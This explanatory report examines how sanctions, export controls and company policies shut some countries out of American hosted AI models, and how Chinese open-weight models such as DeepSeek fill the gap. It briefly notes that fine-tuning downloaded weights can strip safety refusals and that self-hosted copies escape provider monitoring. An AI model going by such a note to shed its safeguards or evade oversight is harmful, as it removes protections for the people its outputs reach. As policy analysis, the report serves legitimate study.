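# Sanctions, open-weight AI models and safety in excluded countries

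## Who is shut out of AI models, and by what rules

Large language models are computer programs that write text and code, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell many of the most capable ones as online services. All three leave Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba, North Korea, Syria and China off their lists of supported countries. Sanctions law requires some of these exclusions, and the companies chose the others based on their own judgement of the risk. People in those countries can still download capable models that other developers have published, and Chinese firms now produce most of the best ones. An excluded country, meaning one whose residents cannot lawfully or officially use the leading American services, may therefore have complete copies of models that can do many of the same tasks.

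This is possible because a trained model depends on its weights (or parameters), the billions of numbers that an algorithm adjusts as the program processes vast amounts of data, until the outputs improve. The surrounding code is often public or easy to reconstruct, so anyone with the weights and enough hardware can usually run the model. The weights are very expensive to produce, and a model without them yields meaningless output, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an American export regulation, explains.

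A hosted model stays on its provider's computers. Users reach it over the internet through an app such as ChatGPT or through an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send it requests. The provider can monitor and filter that traffic and close accounts. An open-weight model has published weights, so anyone with the hardware can download, run and modify it. Running a copy on one's own computers, or on those of a domestic company, is called self-hosting, and the developer cannot monitor its use. The same model can be available in both forms. For example, a Chinese developer may publish a model's weights and also sell access to a copy on its own servers.

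Before release, developers normally put a model through safety training, which teaches it to refuse dangerous requests, such as help with a chemical weapon, and to behave predictably. Safety training changes the weights, so a downloaded copy retains its effects. But anyone who holds the weights can train the model further on new data, a process called fine-tuning that produces a derivative model. Most fine-tuning has ordinary purposes, such as improving a model's Persian or adapting it to a bank's paperwork. It can also weaken the refusals, and the Bureau of Industry and Security gave this as a reason for guarding weights, because having them makes the safeguards easier to remove. A downloaded copy does not include the filters and monitoring that surround a hosted model, which run on the provider's machines.

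Misuse risk is the risk that someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm, for instance to break into a company's network. Accident risk is the risk of harm nobody intended, as when a model gives a clinic the wrong dose or deletes a database while tidying it. American policy has mostly aimed at misuse, but the Biden administration's 2024 security memorandum on AI warned that harm "could occur even without malicious intent" where systems lack protections. A derivative model that nobody has tested since its last round of fine-tuning is a fair example of such a system.

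### Sanctions, export controls and company policy

Reports that a country "is banned from" an AI service conflate several rules made by different parties. The Substack writer okhodjaev, whose essay addresses banks and ministries in Central Asia, says the most common error in commentary on the subject is treating such rules as a single system.

Sanctions are a government's prohibitions on dealing with a country, or with named people and firms. In the United States, the president and Congress impose them, and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control administers them. US sanctions apply to American companies wherever they operate and cover services as well as goods, including chatbot subscriptions. Cuba, Iran and North Korea are under general embargoes, so an American firm may not serve even an ordinary resident unless a licence or exemption applies. The sanctions on Russia and Belarus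 are broad but leave some everyday commerce legal. They cover named banks, officials and manufacturers, along with certain sectors and services. China is under no general embargo. The Treasury can fine violators and prosecutors can bring criminal cases, but banks do much of the daily enforcement by refusing payments.

Export controls apply to specific items. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security lists goods, software and technology that need a government licence to export, depending on the destination, the recipient and the intended use. The requirement still applies when a foreign buyer ships the item onward. The controls on AI began with chips in October 2022, when the Bureau required licences to send advanced computing chips, and the machinery for making them, to China. A year later it extended the chip controls to more countries of concern and to companies headquartered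 in some of those countries, wherever they bought the chips. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to train and run models. Enforcement has been incomplete throughout, and the Bureau itself cited credible reports of Chinese companies buying controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries that the rules did not cover.

Customs officers can inspect a shipment of chips, but access to a hosted model is harder to classify because only its answers leave the provider's data centre. In January 2025 the Bureau expressly placed no new restrictions on API access. But *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use two Anthropic models. okhodjaev considers it legally unresolved whether using a model over the internet is an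 export.

The companies' own lists shut out the most people, because China is on none of them. OpenAI lists only the countries where it supports its API; any place not named is unsupported. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* does the same for the consumer app. In the spring and early summer of 2026, these two lists, Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* and Google's list for its Gemini API all omitted Russia, Belarus, China, Hong Kong, Iran, Cuba, North Korea and Syria.

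Beyond that core, the companies' lists differ too much to be simply copies of the law. Google serves Venezuela, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not. OpenAI serves Afghanistan and Myanmar, which the other two leave out. Only Anthropic leaves out Ethiopia, Sudan, Libya, Yemen, Mali and Nicaragua. OpenAI lists Ukraine "with certain exceptions", presumably the Russian-occupied regions, where separate American embargoes apply. Anthropic and Google list it without qualification.

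A country's absence from a company's list of supported countries is weak evidence of a legal ban. Canada was missing when Anthropic opened its chatbot to users in 95 countries in 2023, as VentureBeat reported in *Anthropic brings Claude AI to more countries, but still no Canada*, and OpenAI's API list omits Kosovo. Neither country is under an embargo. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic cited "legal, regulatory, and security risks" and extended its restrictions to firms majority-owned by companies in unsupported regions. The legal ground alone would be enough to exclude Iranians. Excluding China is a choice about security and competition, which Anthropic could reverse without breaking an embargo.

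Providers enforce these rules mainly by geo-blocking, which means refusing users who appear to be in an unsupported place. They judge location by internet address, phone number and payment card. Anthropic's *I don't have a phone number from a supported location* requires users of its chatbot to be physically in a supported country and to have a phone number from one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that the company may suspend accounts and will block customers who pay by unsupported means. Even legitimate subscribers may have trouble logging in while travelling, and may keep seeing the error message after they return home. These checks stop casual users well enough, but people can buy connections, cards and phone numbers that appear to come from a supported country. Anthropic conceded in 2025 that companies from restricted regions kept getting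 in by various means, including through subsidiaries abroad.

In its best-known crackdown, in July 2024, OpenAI began blocking API traffic from unsupported places more aggressively, including traffic from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. okhodjaev points out that the company removed no country from its list of supported countries. OpenAI had never supported these four, although people often describe the episode as its withdrawal from them.

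Governments in some of these countries also block AI services themselves. Voidly's *AI is blocked two ways*, from a group that tracks internet censorship, distinguishes this from blocking by providers. An American provider that turns away a visitor from Iran receives the request and refuses it, whereas China's national filters stop requests to ChatGPT before they arrive. Lifting American sanctions would therefore not remove China's block. State filters may also target Hugging Face, the American website from which developers around the world download open models. Voidly has put its country counts under review, so they cannot establish how many states block AI services, but the distinction between the two kinds of blocking does not depend on them.

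### Why published weights escape

These barriers do little to restrict a file that anyone can download. Under a clause in American export law much older than the current models, the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is "published" once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on passing it further. Posting it on a public internet site is enough. Published material is not "subject to" the Export Administration Regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* makes checking whether the regulations apply the first step in any exporter's analysis, since they impose no obligations where neither the item nor the activity is subject to them. The text in force in August 2026 had not been amended since April 2024, so neither the Biden administration's AI rule nor the events of June 2026 had changed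 it.

The clause exempting published material has exceptions. Some published encryption software is still controlled, as are computer files posted online for making a firearm, if they are ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool. The firearms exception shows that the exemption is a policy choice. Regulators could write a similar exception for model weights they considered as dangerous as printable guns, but it would be hard to enforce, especially against a Chinese company posting a model from China.

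The exemption removes published files from the export regulations, but sanctions are a separate body of law. If an Iranian ministry paid an American consultancy to install and maintain a freely downloadable model, the consultancy would be selling a service to an embargoed country, even if the export regulations didn't cover the file.

The United States has made one serious attempt to control model weights by general rule, and it left the exemption for published weights in place. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, was issued on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It would have imposed the first export controls on model weights, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. Exporters would have needed a licence to send the unpublished weights of a closed model to any destination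 if its training took at least 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security used computation as a proxy for capability because the two tend to rise together. The rule made an exception for trusted companies from the United States and eighteen partner countries, with a presumption of denial outside those countries. Iran, Syria and North Korea faced an additional anti-terrorism licence requirement. The rule also covered foreign models trained on chips under American jurisdiction.

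The Bureau justified this strictness by noting that leaked weights can be copied like any other file, so one diversion could spread them across the world. A terrorist group that obtained them could keep the model's full capabilities permanently, because no provider could cut it off.

That argument also applies to weights that a developer publishes on purpose, but the Bureau exempted those for several reasons. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks "for now", because small companies could build specialised products such as translation tools and independent researchers could examine the models for dangers. Finally, it conceded that controls on capable models below the frontier would not work, because these models were already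 on computers all over the world and foreign developers would go on supplying them.

The exemption extended to derivative models. Someone could take published weights and train them further without bringing the result under control, provided that the extra training stayed within the higher of two limits:

- 2 × 10^25 operations;
- 25 percent of the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one.

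The percentage becomes the higher limit once that number passes 8 × 10^25. Both limits are generous. A fifth of the computation used to train a 10^26 model is far more than fine-tuning normally takes, so nearly all local adaptation of an open model would have stayed outside the rule, including adaptation that removed its refusals.

The scheme also exempted closed models weaker than the most powerful open-weight model, since no one would have reason to steal them when a better model was free to download. Each stronger open release, whether from a developer in Hangzhou or California, would therefore have shrunk the set of closed models under control.

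The rule never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it was withdrawing the rule and told its officials not to enforce it (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The Bureau promised a formal regulation to complete the withdrawal, and a replacement later. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* described the rescission as "initiated", with no timetable for the remaining steps. The withdrawal removed the planned licence requirements for closed weights and changed nothing for open ones. Writing more than a year later, Khawam starts from the same premise as the Bureau's own analysis, that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that export controls can work only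 at chokepoints elsewhere.

### Four routes to a capable model

A person or organisation in an excluded country has four ways to use a capable model, and they differ greatly in who monitors that use.

| Route | Who can see the use | Who can stop it | Whose safeguards apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| American hosted service, through evasion | The American provider, and any reseller in between | The provider; the US government, acting through it | The provider's: safety training, filters and monitoring |
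| Chinese hosted service | The Chinese provider, and potentially the Chinese state | The provider; the Chinese government; local network filters | The Chinese provider's |
| Downloaded model on a domestic cloud | The domestic operator, and potentially its government | The operator and its government | What remains of the developer's safety training, plus any filters the operator adds |
| Downloaded model run privately | The user | The user, or someone with power over the user or the machines | What remains of the safety training, if the user leaves it in |

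Evasion means reaching an American service through a virtual private network (which makes a connection appear to come from another country), a borrowed phone number, a foreign bank card or a reseller's account. It breaks the provider's terms and may break the law. American companies also learn more from this route than from any other, because the provider's systems process every request, even though the provider may be wrong about where the customer is. Its staff can investigate a suspicious pattern and close the account.

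Users of a Chinese hosted service swap that kind of American oversight for Chinese oversight. The provider can watch for abuse and cut people off much as OpenAI can, and its safeguards reflect what it and its regulators care about. Customers also send their data abroad. okhodjaev argues that a bank would rarely lose access to a foreign service but would send customer records across the border every day the service runs.

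A domestic cloud company that downloads a Chinese model and rents out access to it resembles a hosted provider from the customer's side. It can log requests and suspend users, while the developer in China can neither see this activity nor cut off access. okhodjaev argues that the local company still depends on the developer for new versions and cannot find out what went into the training data, and that no shutoff ever reveals this dependence. For misuse, it matters more who runs the cloud. An operator that answers to a hostile government may monitor its users closely and have no objection to what some of them are doing.

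People who run a model privately don't depend on an operator to give them access, but they still need hardware, and chip controls still limit access to that to some extent. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Compressed to half a byte each, those parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, about the entire memory of ten Nvidia H200 data-centre chips with 141 gigabytes each, before the model has processed a single request. A ministry or a large bank could plausibly assemble such a machine, by smuggling if necessary, but a student in Havana would have to run a much smaller model on a laptop or use somebody else's servers. Network blocks are less of an obstacle, since one person with a working connection can download the file and pass it on by disk.

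Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open weights as a hedge even for American allies, arguing that the producing state can withdraw access to the leading hosted models within days. Excluded countries have been subject to that power from the start. Displacement occurs when a block moves users from a monitored American service to one of the other routes. How much occurs depends on whether people can find another model good enough for their task.

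## Whether blocking makes people switch: Belarus, Cuba, Syria and the June 2026 cut-off

A student in Minsk who cannot open ChatGPT may get round the block, switch to another chatbot or do without. The claim that exclusion causes displacement is true only if many people switch to models that American companies cannot monitor. If most people get round the block instead, American providers still process their requests, and if most give up, the country uses less AI.

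The most obvious alternative for blocked users is DeepSeek. In January 2025, the Chinese company released a model that could compete with the top American systems, published its weights and offered a free chatbot on the web and on phones. Estimates of DeepSeek's popularity in different countries provide some evidence of whether blocked users switch. More evidence comes from June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two best models from customers who already relied on them.

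### DeepSeek's share by country

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) gives DeepSeek 89 percent of the AI market in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. Microsoft printed numbers for only those four countries and shaded the others on a map in broad bands. Journalists supplied figures for other countries, and these conflict. The Associated Press story *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says*, carried by AM 590 The Answer, gives about 25 percent for Iran, 23 percent for Syria, and 11 to 14 percent for a group of African countries that includes Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger. But Criddle (2026), in the *Financial Times* article *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west*, reported 18 percent for Ethiopia and 17 percent for Zimbabwe, also from Microsoft's research.

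| Country | Leading American services | DeepSeek's share, 2025 | Working-age people using AI, second half of 2025 | The same, first quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus | None | 56% | 8.4% | 9.6% |
| Cuba | None | 49% | 6.1% | 6.7% |
| Russia | None | 43% | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| Iran | None | About 25% | 10.7% | 12.6% |
| Syria | None | About 23% | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| Ethiopia | OpenAI and Google, not Anthropic | 11–14% or 18% | 6.8% (regional average) | 7.6% (regional average) |
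| Zimbabwe | Available | 11–14% or 17% | 7.6% | 8.5% |

Criddle also ranked the ten countries where DeepSeek's share is largest: China, Belarus, Cuba, Russia, Iran, Syria, Turkmenistan, Ethiopia, Zimbabwe and Eritrea. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all leave the top six off their lists. The only other places all three leave off are Hong Kong and North Korea, which do not appear in Microsoft's tables of AI use. This overlap suggests that exclusion contributes to DeepSeek's large share in those six countries.

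The contrast with rich countries is even sharper. In *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, Mollins, Descubes and colleagues (2026) studied web traffic to chatbots in the member countries of the Global Partnership on AI, a group built around the OECD, and found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini accounted for essentially all of it. Their method counts a person who uses both ChatGPT and DeepSeek only once, so the result could hide some DeepSeek use, but very few people in those countries seem to use DeepSeek alone.

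### How Microsoft made the estimates

Windows computers send Microsoft diagnostic data unless the user opts out. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, used those logs to find visits to a list of AI sites, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. They left out people with less than 90 minutes of use in a month, and then scaled the result up to each country's working-age population:

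AI user share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of the population with a desktop device) × (mobile scaling factor)

The mobile factor is based on the ratio of mobile to desktop traffic across the web, so the method assumes that people divide their AI use between phones and computers as they do the rest of their browsing. Where unusually few users share diagnostic data, the researchers blend the country's own figure with the world average. If a country's opt-in rate is half the average, the two figures count equally. For example, if 5 percent of the users Microsoft could observe there used AI and the world average was 15 percent, the blended figure would be 10 percent.

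The points above concern overall AI use. Misra and colleagues do not explain how Microsoft calculates DeepSeek's market share, which could be a share of people, visits or time. They warn that their data is limited in Russia and Iran, and partly in China. Their list of sites omits Doubao and Kimi, two popular Chinese chatbots, so if the market shares are based on the same list, DeepSeek's 89 percent share in China is too high. Evasion could distort the other figures. If Microsoft locates a computer by its internet address, someone in Minsk who reaches ChatGPT through a German server counts as a user in Germany, and DeepSeek's share in Belarus looks larger than it is.

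Bright Simons of IMANI, a Ghanaian think tank, told the *Financial Times* that there was no "scientifically rigorous way" to tell whether DeepSeek was pulling ahead in Africa. Microsoft also has an interest in the subject because it sells a rival chatbot and owns part of OpenAI. These problems matter most when comparing countries with similar figures. An error of ten percentage points would still leave Belarus far above Ethiopia, but it could put Ethiopia above Syria.

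### Price, phones, low use and censorship

Microsoft's explanation relies heavily on price. DeepSeek's chatbot cost nothing and needed no credit card, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the *Financial Times* that Chinese state subsidies let companies undercut American ones. Price probably explains some of DeepSeek's following in Africa, but it doesn't explain how the countries rank. Misra and colleagues list GDP per head at about $1,270 in Ethiopia and $640 in Niger, against $7,830 in Belarus and $13,820 in Russia. If price were decisive, DeepSeek should do better in Niger than in Russia. ChatGPT also has a free version. And not needing a credit card is an advantage partly because of sanctions, since many Russians' and Belarusians' bank cards no longer work abroad.

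Several news reports mention phones, and the Euronews version, Desmarais's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says*, attributes to Microsoft the claim that DeepSeek is the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese makers. Microsoft's published report does not mention preinstallation. It describes promotion, partnerships and integration with telecom services, some involving Huawei, in African markets, not in Belarus or Cuba. Microsoft's logs also come mainly from Windows computers, where a phone's default app has no direct effect. Preinstallation may well be how some people in Havana first come across DeepSeek, but Microsoft's figures can't show that.

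A more serious problem is that DeepSeek's share can rise because the market shrinks. Suppose that 80 people in every thousand use ChatGPT and 10 use DeepSeek, which gives DeepSeek an 11 percent share. If a block then makes 70 of the ChatGPT users give up on AI, each service has 10 users and DeepSeek's share rises to 50 percent, although nobody has switched.

Overall AI use is low in the excluded countries. In the second half of 2025, 8.4 percent of working-age people in Belarus used AI, against 22.4 percent in neighbouring Lithuania and 28.5 percent in Poland. The figure was 6.1 percent in Cuba and 22.7 percent in the Dominican Republic. Among people who were online, 7.9 percent of Cubans used AI in the first half of 2025, compared with 24 percent of Dominicans, so poor internet access is not the main reason. Exclusion can't be the whole reason either, because use is about as low in Ukraine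 (9.0 percent) and Armenia (6.6 percent), where the American services are available.

If DeepSeek's share counts people, multiplying it by overall AI use gives a rough check on whether anyone switched. In Belarus, 8.4 percent of working-age people use AI and DeepSeek's share is 56 percent, so 4.7 percent of working-age people use DeepSeek. The same calculation gives 3.4 percent in Russia, 3.0 percent in Cuba and roughly 1 percent in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe. Even if DeepSeek had 5 percent of the market in Poland, it would reach only 1.4 percent of working-age Poles. DeepSeek therefore appears to have more users per head in Belarus, Cuba and Russia than in countries with open access, which could not result solely from people giving up on ChatGPT. In Syria the figure is 1.6 percent, barely above Ethiopia and Zimbabwe.

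Overall AI use is about 20 percentage points lower in Belarus than in Poland, while the extra DeepSeek users in Belarus amount to only three or four points. If Belarusians with open access would use AI about as much as Poles do, far more of them have gone without AI than have switched. Ukraine's low figure is a reason for caution, but the comparison with Poland is at least as plausible as the assumption that everyone switches.

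Government censorship also explains part of the ranking. China blocks ChatGPT itself, so a domestic chatbot would probably lead there whatever OpenAI did. Turkmenistan, seventh on the list, has one of the most heavily censored internets in the world. DeepSeek's share in Iran is less than half its share in Belarus, even though Iran faces a stricter American embargo and its government also filters the internet. Many Iranians use virtual private networks to get past those filters, and the same tools help them reach ChatGPT, which may be why other services have about three quarters of the Iranian market. Politics could also play a part, since Belarus, Cuba and Russia are all on good terms with China and Chinese products may be more welcome there.

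Venezuela is only partly excluded, since OpenAI and Anthropic refuse to serve it but Google does not. It is not among the ten countries where DeepSeek is strongest, so one good American service may be enough to keep most people from switching. The evidence is thin because Microsoft appears to pool Venezuela's usage data with those of three small neighbours.

A comparison over time would be stronger than these comparisons between countries. But Belarusians and Cubans never had official access to the leading American chatbots, so nobody can measure what happened when they lost it. A good substitute, DeepSeek, arrived in January 2025. Misra and colleagues report that the share of working-age people using AI in China rose from 8 to 20 percent within months of DeepSeek's launch, while the American share stayed at about 25 percent. That is what one would expect if many Chinese people had wanted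 a good chatbot and had no easy way to get one. But DeepSeek launched in its home market and language, so Belarus may not have seen the same jump.

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives later figures, but only for overall use. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, AI use grew by 31 percent in Iran, 28 percent in Belarus and 25 percent in Russia, compared with about 18 percent worldwide. Growth in Cuba was roughly the same as the worldwide rate. Exclusion is evidently not preventing growth, but the totals do not show whether the new users chose DeepSeek, a Russian chatbot or ChatGPT through a foreign connection.

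Exclusion most likely accounts for a good part of DeepSeek's lead in Belarus, Cuba and Russia, a smaller part in Iran and perhaps very little in Syria. Nobody has yet separated the people who switched because of exclusion from those who would have picked DeepSeek anyway.

### Syria as a test in reverse

Syria could provide the missing comparison over time. The United States ended its main sanctions programme against the country in the summer of 2025, which removed much of the legal reason for refusing Syrian customers. If Syrians had been using DeepSeek because they were excluded from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, some should switch back once those services open to them.

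Company policy continued to exclude Syrians after the main sanctions had ended. In the spring and early summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all still left Syria off their lists of supported countries. They may have stayed away because some export controls remained, because banks were wary of Syrian payments, or because the market was too small to be worth a legal review.

AI use in Syria rose from 6.7 percent of working-age people in the first half of 2025 to 7.5 percent in the first quarter of 2026. This growth of about 12 percent was slower than in the world as a whole and in neighbouring Iraq, where use grew by about 21 percent. There is no sign of a surge after the sanctions ended, and there was little reason to expect one without new access. DeepSeek's share of about 23 percent dates from the January 2026 report, and the May update has no newer figure. Testing whether blocking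 makes people switch will become possible only if an American company starts serving Syria and Microsoft, or someone else, measures what people use before and after.

### A Chinese website, not downloaded weights

Microsoft's logs record visits to chatbot sites, so DeepSeek's share in Belarus or Cuba mainly measures the popularity of a Chinese hosted model. The logs don't include people who run downloaded weights on their own machines. Visits to a Russian service built on Chinese weights would be recorded under that service's name.

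This matters because Microsoft describes DeepSeek's rise and then warns that open-source systems can spread "with limited oversight". The warning is reasonable, but it concerns downloaded models, and the market shares are not evidence of how many people use those models. A free website could have attracted the same users even if DeepSeek had never published its weights.

The two routes differ considerably in safety. DeepSeek controls the model behind its website and can still turn away abusers. But American investigators lose the chance to see a request for help with malware, trace the people behind it and warn their targets. How much protection remains depends on what abuse DeepSeek looks for and whom it tells.

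Accident risk also depends on how carefully DeepSeek tested its chatbot. A Cuban nurse who asks it about a dose, for example, is relying on the company's testing on medical questions in Spanish. That testing could be better or worse than ChatGPT's, and market share doesn't indicate which.

The figures are least informative about the most dangerous users. A state hacking group is a tiny part of any country's population, so it could move from ChatGPT to a private copy of DeepSeek's model without changing the national estimate. The number of ordinary Belarusians who switched would therefore not show whether hackers did.

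### The June 2026 cut-off

In June 2026 Anthropic's two most capable models were Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company had earlier judged its Mythos model too powerful for public release without safeguards, and had given selected institutions early access so they could look for security flaws. Participants came from about fifteen countries, including Japan and South Korea.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that the Commerce Department had ordered it to stop providing its two most advanced models to anyone outside the United States. Gordon (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that the order also covered foreign nationals inside the country, including some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign nationals from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries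 lost access without warning and, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, had no remedy under their contracts.

The department authorised release to specific trusted partners before the end of June, according to a legal update by the law firm Mayer Brown that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Both models returned on 1 July, nineteen days after Anthropic announced the order. By then the restrictions also affected OpenAI, which had accepted that the government would have to approve each customer for its latest model, GPT-5.6.

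The June 2026 cut-off is in one respect a better test than comparing Belarus with Ethiopia, because the same customers had the models one day and lost them the next. But it is a poor match for the excluded countries in other respects. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models and other American services, which Cubans cannot officially do. The interruption was also short, and a company has little reason to rebuild its software around a new model if it expects the old one back within weeks.

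The available usage figures come from OpenRouter, a platform that passes developers' requests to many models. In the week before Gordon's article of 16 June, the four most used models there came from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi. Most of that week had passed before Anthropic announced the order, so the order cannot have caused their high ranking.

In July, Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reported that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter had fallen from 55 percent to 33 percent between January and June. That is an average loss of more than four percentage points a month, and nearly all of the period came before the export order was announced on 12 June. Determining whether the decline accelerated after the announcement would require daily or weekly figures from before and after it.

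Price could explain the earlier decline. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), while Fable 5 cost $50, about fourteen times as much. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they have chosen a platform that makes changing models easy. A bank with an annual contract would probably switch more slowly.

OpenRouter sends requests for open-weight models to third-party servers, so its figures, like Microsoft's, describe hosted use. Download counts would come closer to measuring a move to self-hosting, but a developer may download a model and never run it, and one downloaded copy can serve thousands of people.

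Much of the talk of a surge in June relied on weaker evidence. Shares in Knowledge Atlas, a Chinese developer better known as z.ai, rose by over 30 percent in Hong Kong on Monday 15 June. The company had just released GLM-5.2, a new open-weight model, so investors may have been responding to that as well as to the cut-off. In either case, they were betting on future customers. Knowledge Atlas also posted that advanced AI should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules", but it publishes its weights and so had a commercial interest in saying this.

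Independent observers mostly offered predictions. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research expected the order to increase the use of Chinese open-weight models. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge thought companies and governments would explore alternatives, including France's Mistral, Canada's Cohere and Chinese developers. Haitham Mengad, who co-founded an AI music company, told Hürriyet Daily News that the episode was "a powerful moment" for seeing open source as an alternative. The article does not mention his company switching to one.

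Some customers had reason to stay with American models. DeepSeek estimated that its latest model was three to six months behind the leading ones. GLM-5.2 came close to the top American models on several benchmarks, and either it or DeepSeek's model might have been an adequate substitute for routine programming. Institutions that had used Mythos to find security flaws stood to lose more by switching. According to Gordon, Japan responded by suggesting that it might turn to OpenAI, another American supplier, to strengthen its cyber defences.

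Any larger effect would probably take longer to appear. A ministry that has seen a model disappear overnight has good reason to keep a downloaded one in reserve, even if it still uses the American service every day. South Korea was already running a state-backed competition to develop Korean-language models, and Sung Kim, founder of the Korean start-up Upstage, responded to the order by calling for the country to become as self-reliant as it could. Such projects take years, so any that the order prompted would not have shown up in June's usage figures.

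## China: from blocked customer to main supplier of open-weight models

The Chinese developers that investors backed after the June cut-off had themselves spent years under American restrictions. They cannot officially use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or freely buy the advanced chips that such models need. Yet they produce most of the best open-weight models. In December 2025, *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) counted 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories that ranked above the best American open model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where the public votes for the better of two answers.

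### From the chip controls to DeepSeek R1

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. OpenAI launched ChatGPT the following month, and Chinese companies found themselves behind in a technology that depended on chips they could no longer easily buy. Many of their laboratories started from Llama, a family of models whose weights Meta had published.

The controls reduced the supply of chips but did not cut it off. Nvidia designed a slower chip for China, the H800, that stayed within the 2022 limits. The Commerce Department stopped H800 sales in October 2023, but this did not affect chips already in Chinese data centres. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model of December 2024 describes training it on 2,048 H800s.

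Access to American models narrowed later, when OpenAI stepped up its blocking of Chinese API traffic in July 2024 and Anthropic introduced its rule on Chinese-owned firms in September 2025. Anthropic said it was worried partly about distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. A Chinese laboratory that reaches Claude through a reseller could use the answers to improve a model and then publish it, and anyone in Tehran could download it. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) gives distillation as one reason Chinese models cost little to train.

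DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. Nvidia then lost more market value in one day than any company had in American stock market history, because investors had assumed that models of this quality required far more chips. DeepSeek also used R1's worked answers to train smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, based on Qwen (Alibaba's open models) and Llama. The smallest run on a laptop.

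### Did the controls cause the turn to open weights?

A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that American policy "forced Chinese AI companies into the open-source, low-cost model". This gives one explanation for why the models are cheap to run and why their developers publish them, but the two facts need separate explanations.

Chip scarcity explains the low cost of Chinese models fairly well. Most leading Chinese laboratories use a design called mixture of experts, which splits much of a model into many small parts and sends each token through only a few of them. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, less than 6 percent, on any one token. This saves most of the arithmetic, although the whole model must still fit in memory. Meinhardt and colleagues link the design's popularity in China to the chip controls. But the French company Mistral used it earlier without facing such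 controls, so scarcity is not the only reason to adopt it.

Scarcity alone does not explain why Chinese companies publish their weights, because a company with an efficient model can keep the weights private and sell cheap access. Fortune suggests that publishing let Chinese firms draw on researchers around the world. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, add that open weights give Chinese chipmakers a model to optimise their products for. DeepSeek and Z.ai also have no large cloud business, and a laboratory that cannot serve millions of customers loses less by letting other companies run its model.

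The dates fit the claim badly. In August 2022, two months before the chip controls, researchers at Tsinghua University, where Z.ai began, offered the weights of a model called GLM-130B to applicants. They had trained it on Nvidia A100 chips, which the controls soon blocked. DeepSeek's success did not start the practice either, because Alibaba, which launched Qwen in April 2023, was publishing weights by that August, well over a year before R1. OpenAI's July 2024 crackdown also came too late to have started it, since DeepSeek-V2, GLM-4 and Qwen2 had all appeared in the preceding ten weeks.

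Baidu is also a problem for the claim. It faced the same chip controls as Alibaba but kept its best models closed, and its chief executive publicly defended that choice. It reversed course only in June 2025, after DeepSeek's free models had put pressure on other developers. Meta published Llama's weights even though it could buy all the chips it wanted.

The search for foreign users is a better explanation of why firms publish. A little-known company in Hangzhou has trouble persuading a bank in Jakarta to send it data, but the bank's engineers can download a free model and test it the same afternoon. Alibaba hopes that some of those engineers will later rent its cloud computers. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot's revenue from paid access has tripled since it released Kimi K3, whose weights are free. Customers still pay for access because few own the hardware to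 run a model of that size. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes a wider feedback loop in which adoption brings improvements that attract more adoption. By March 2026, developers had posted more than 100,000 derivative models of Qwen on Hugging Face.

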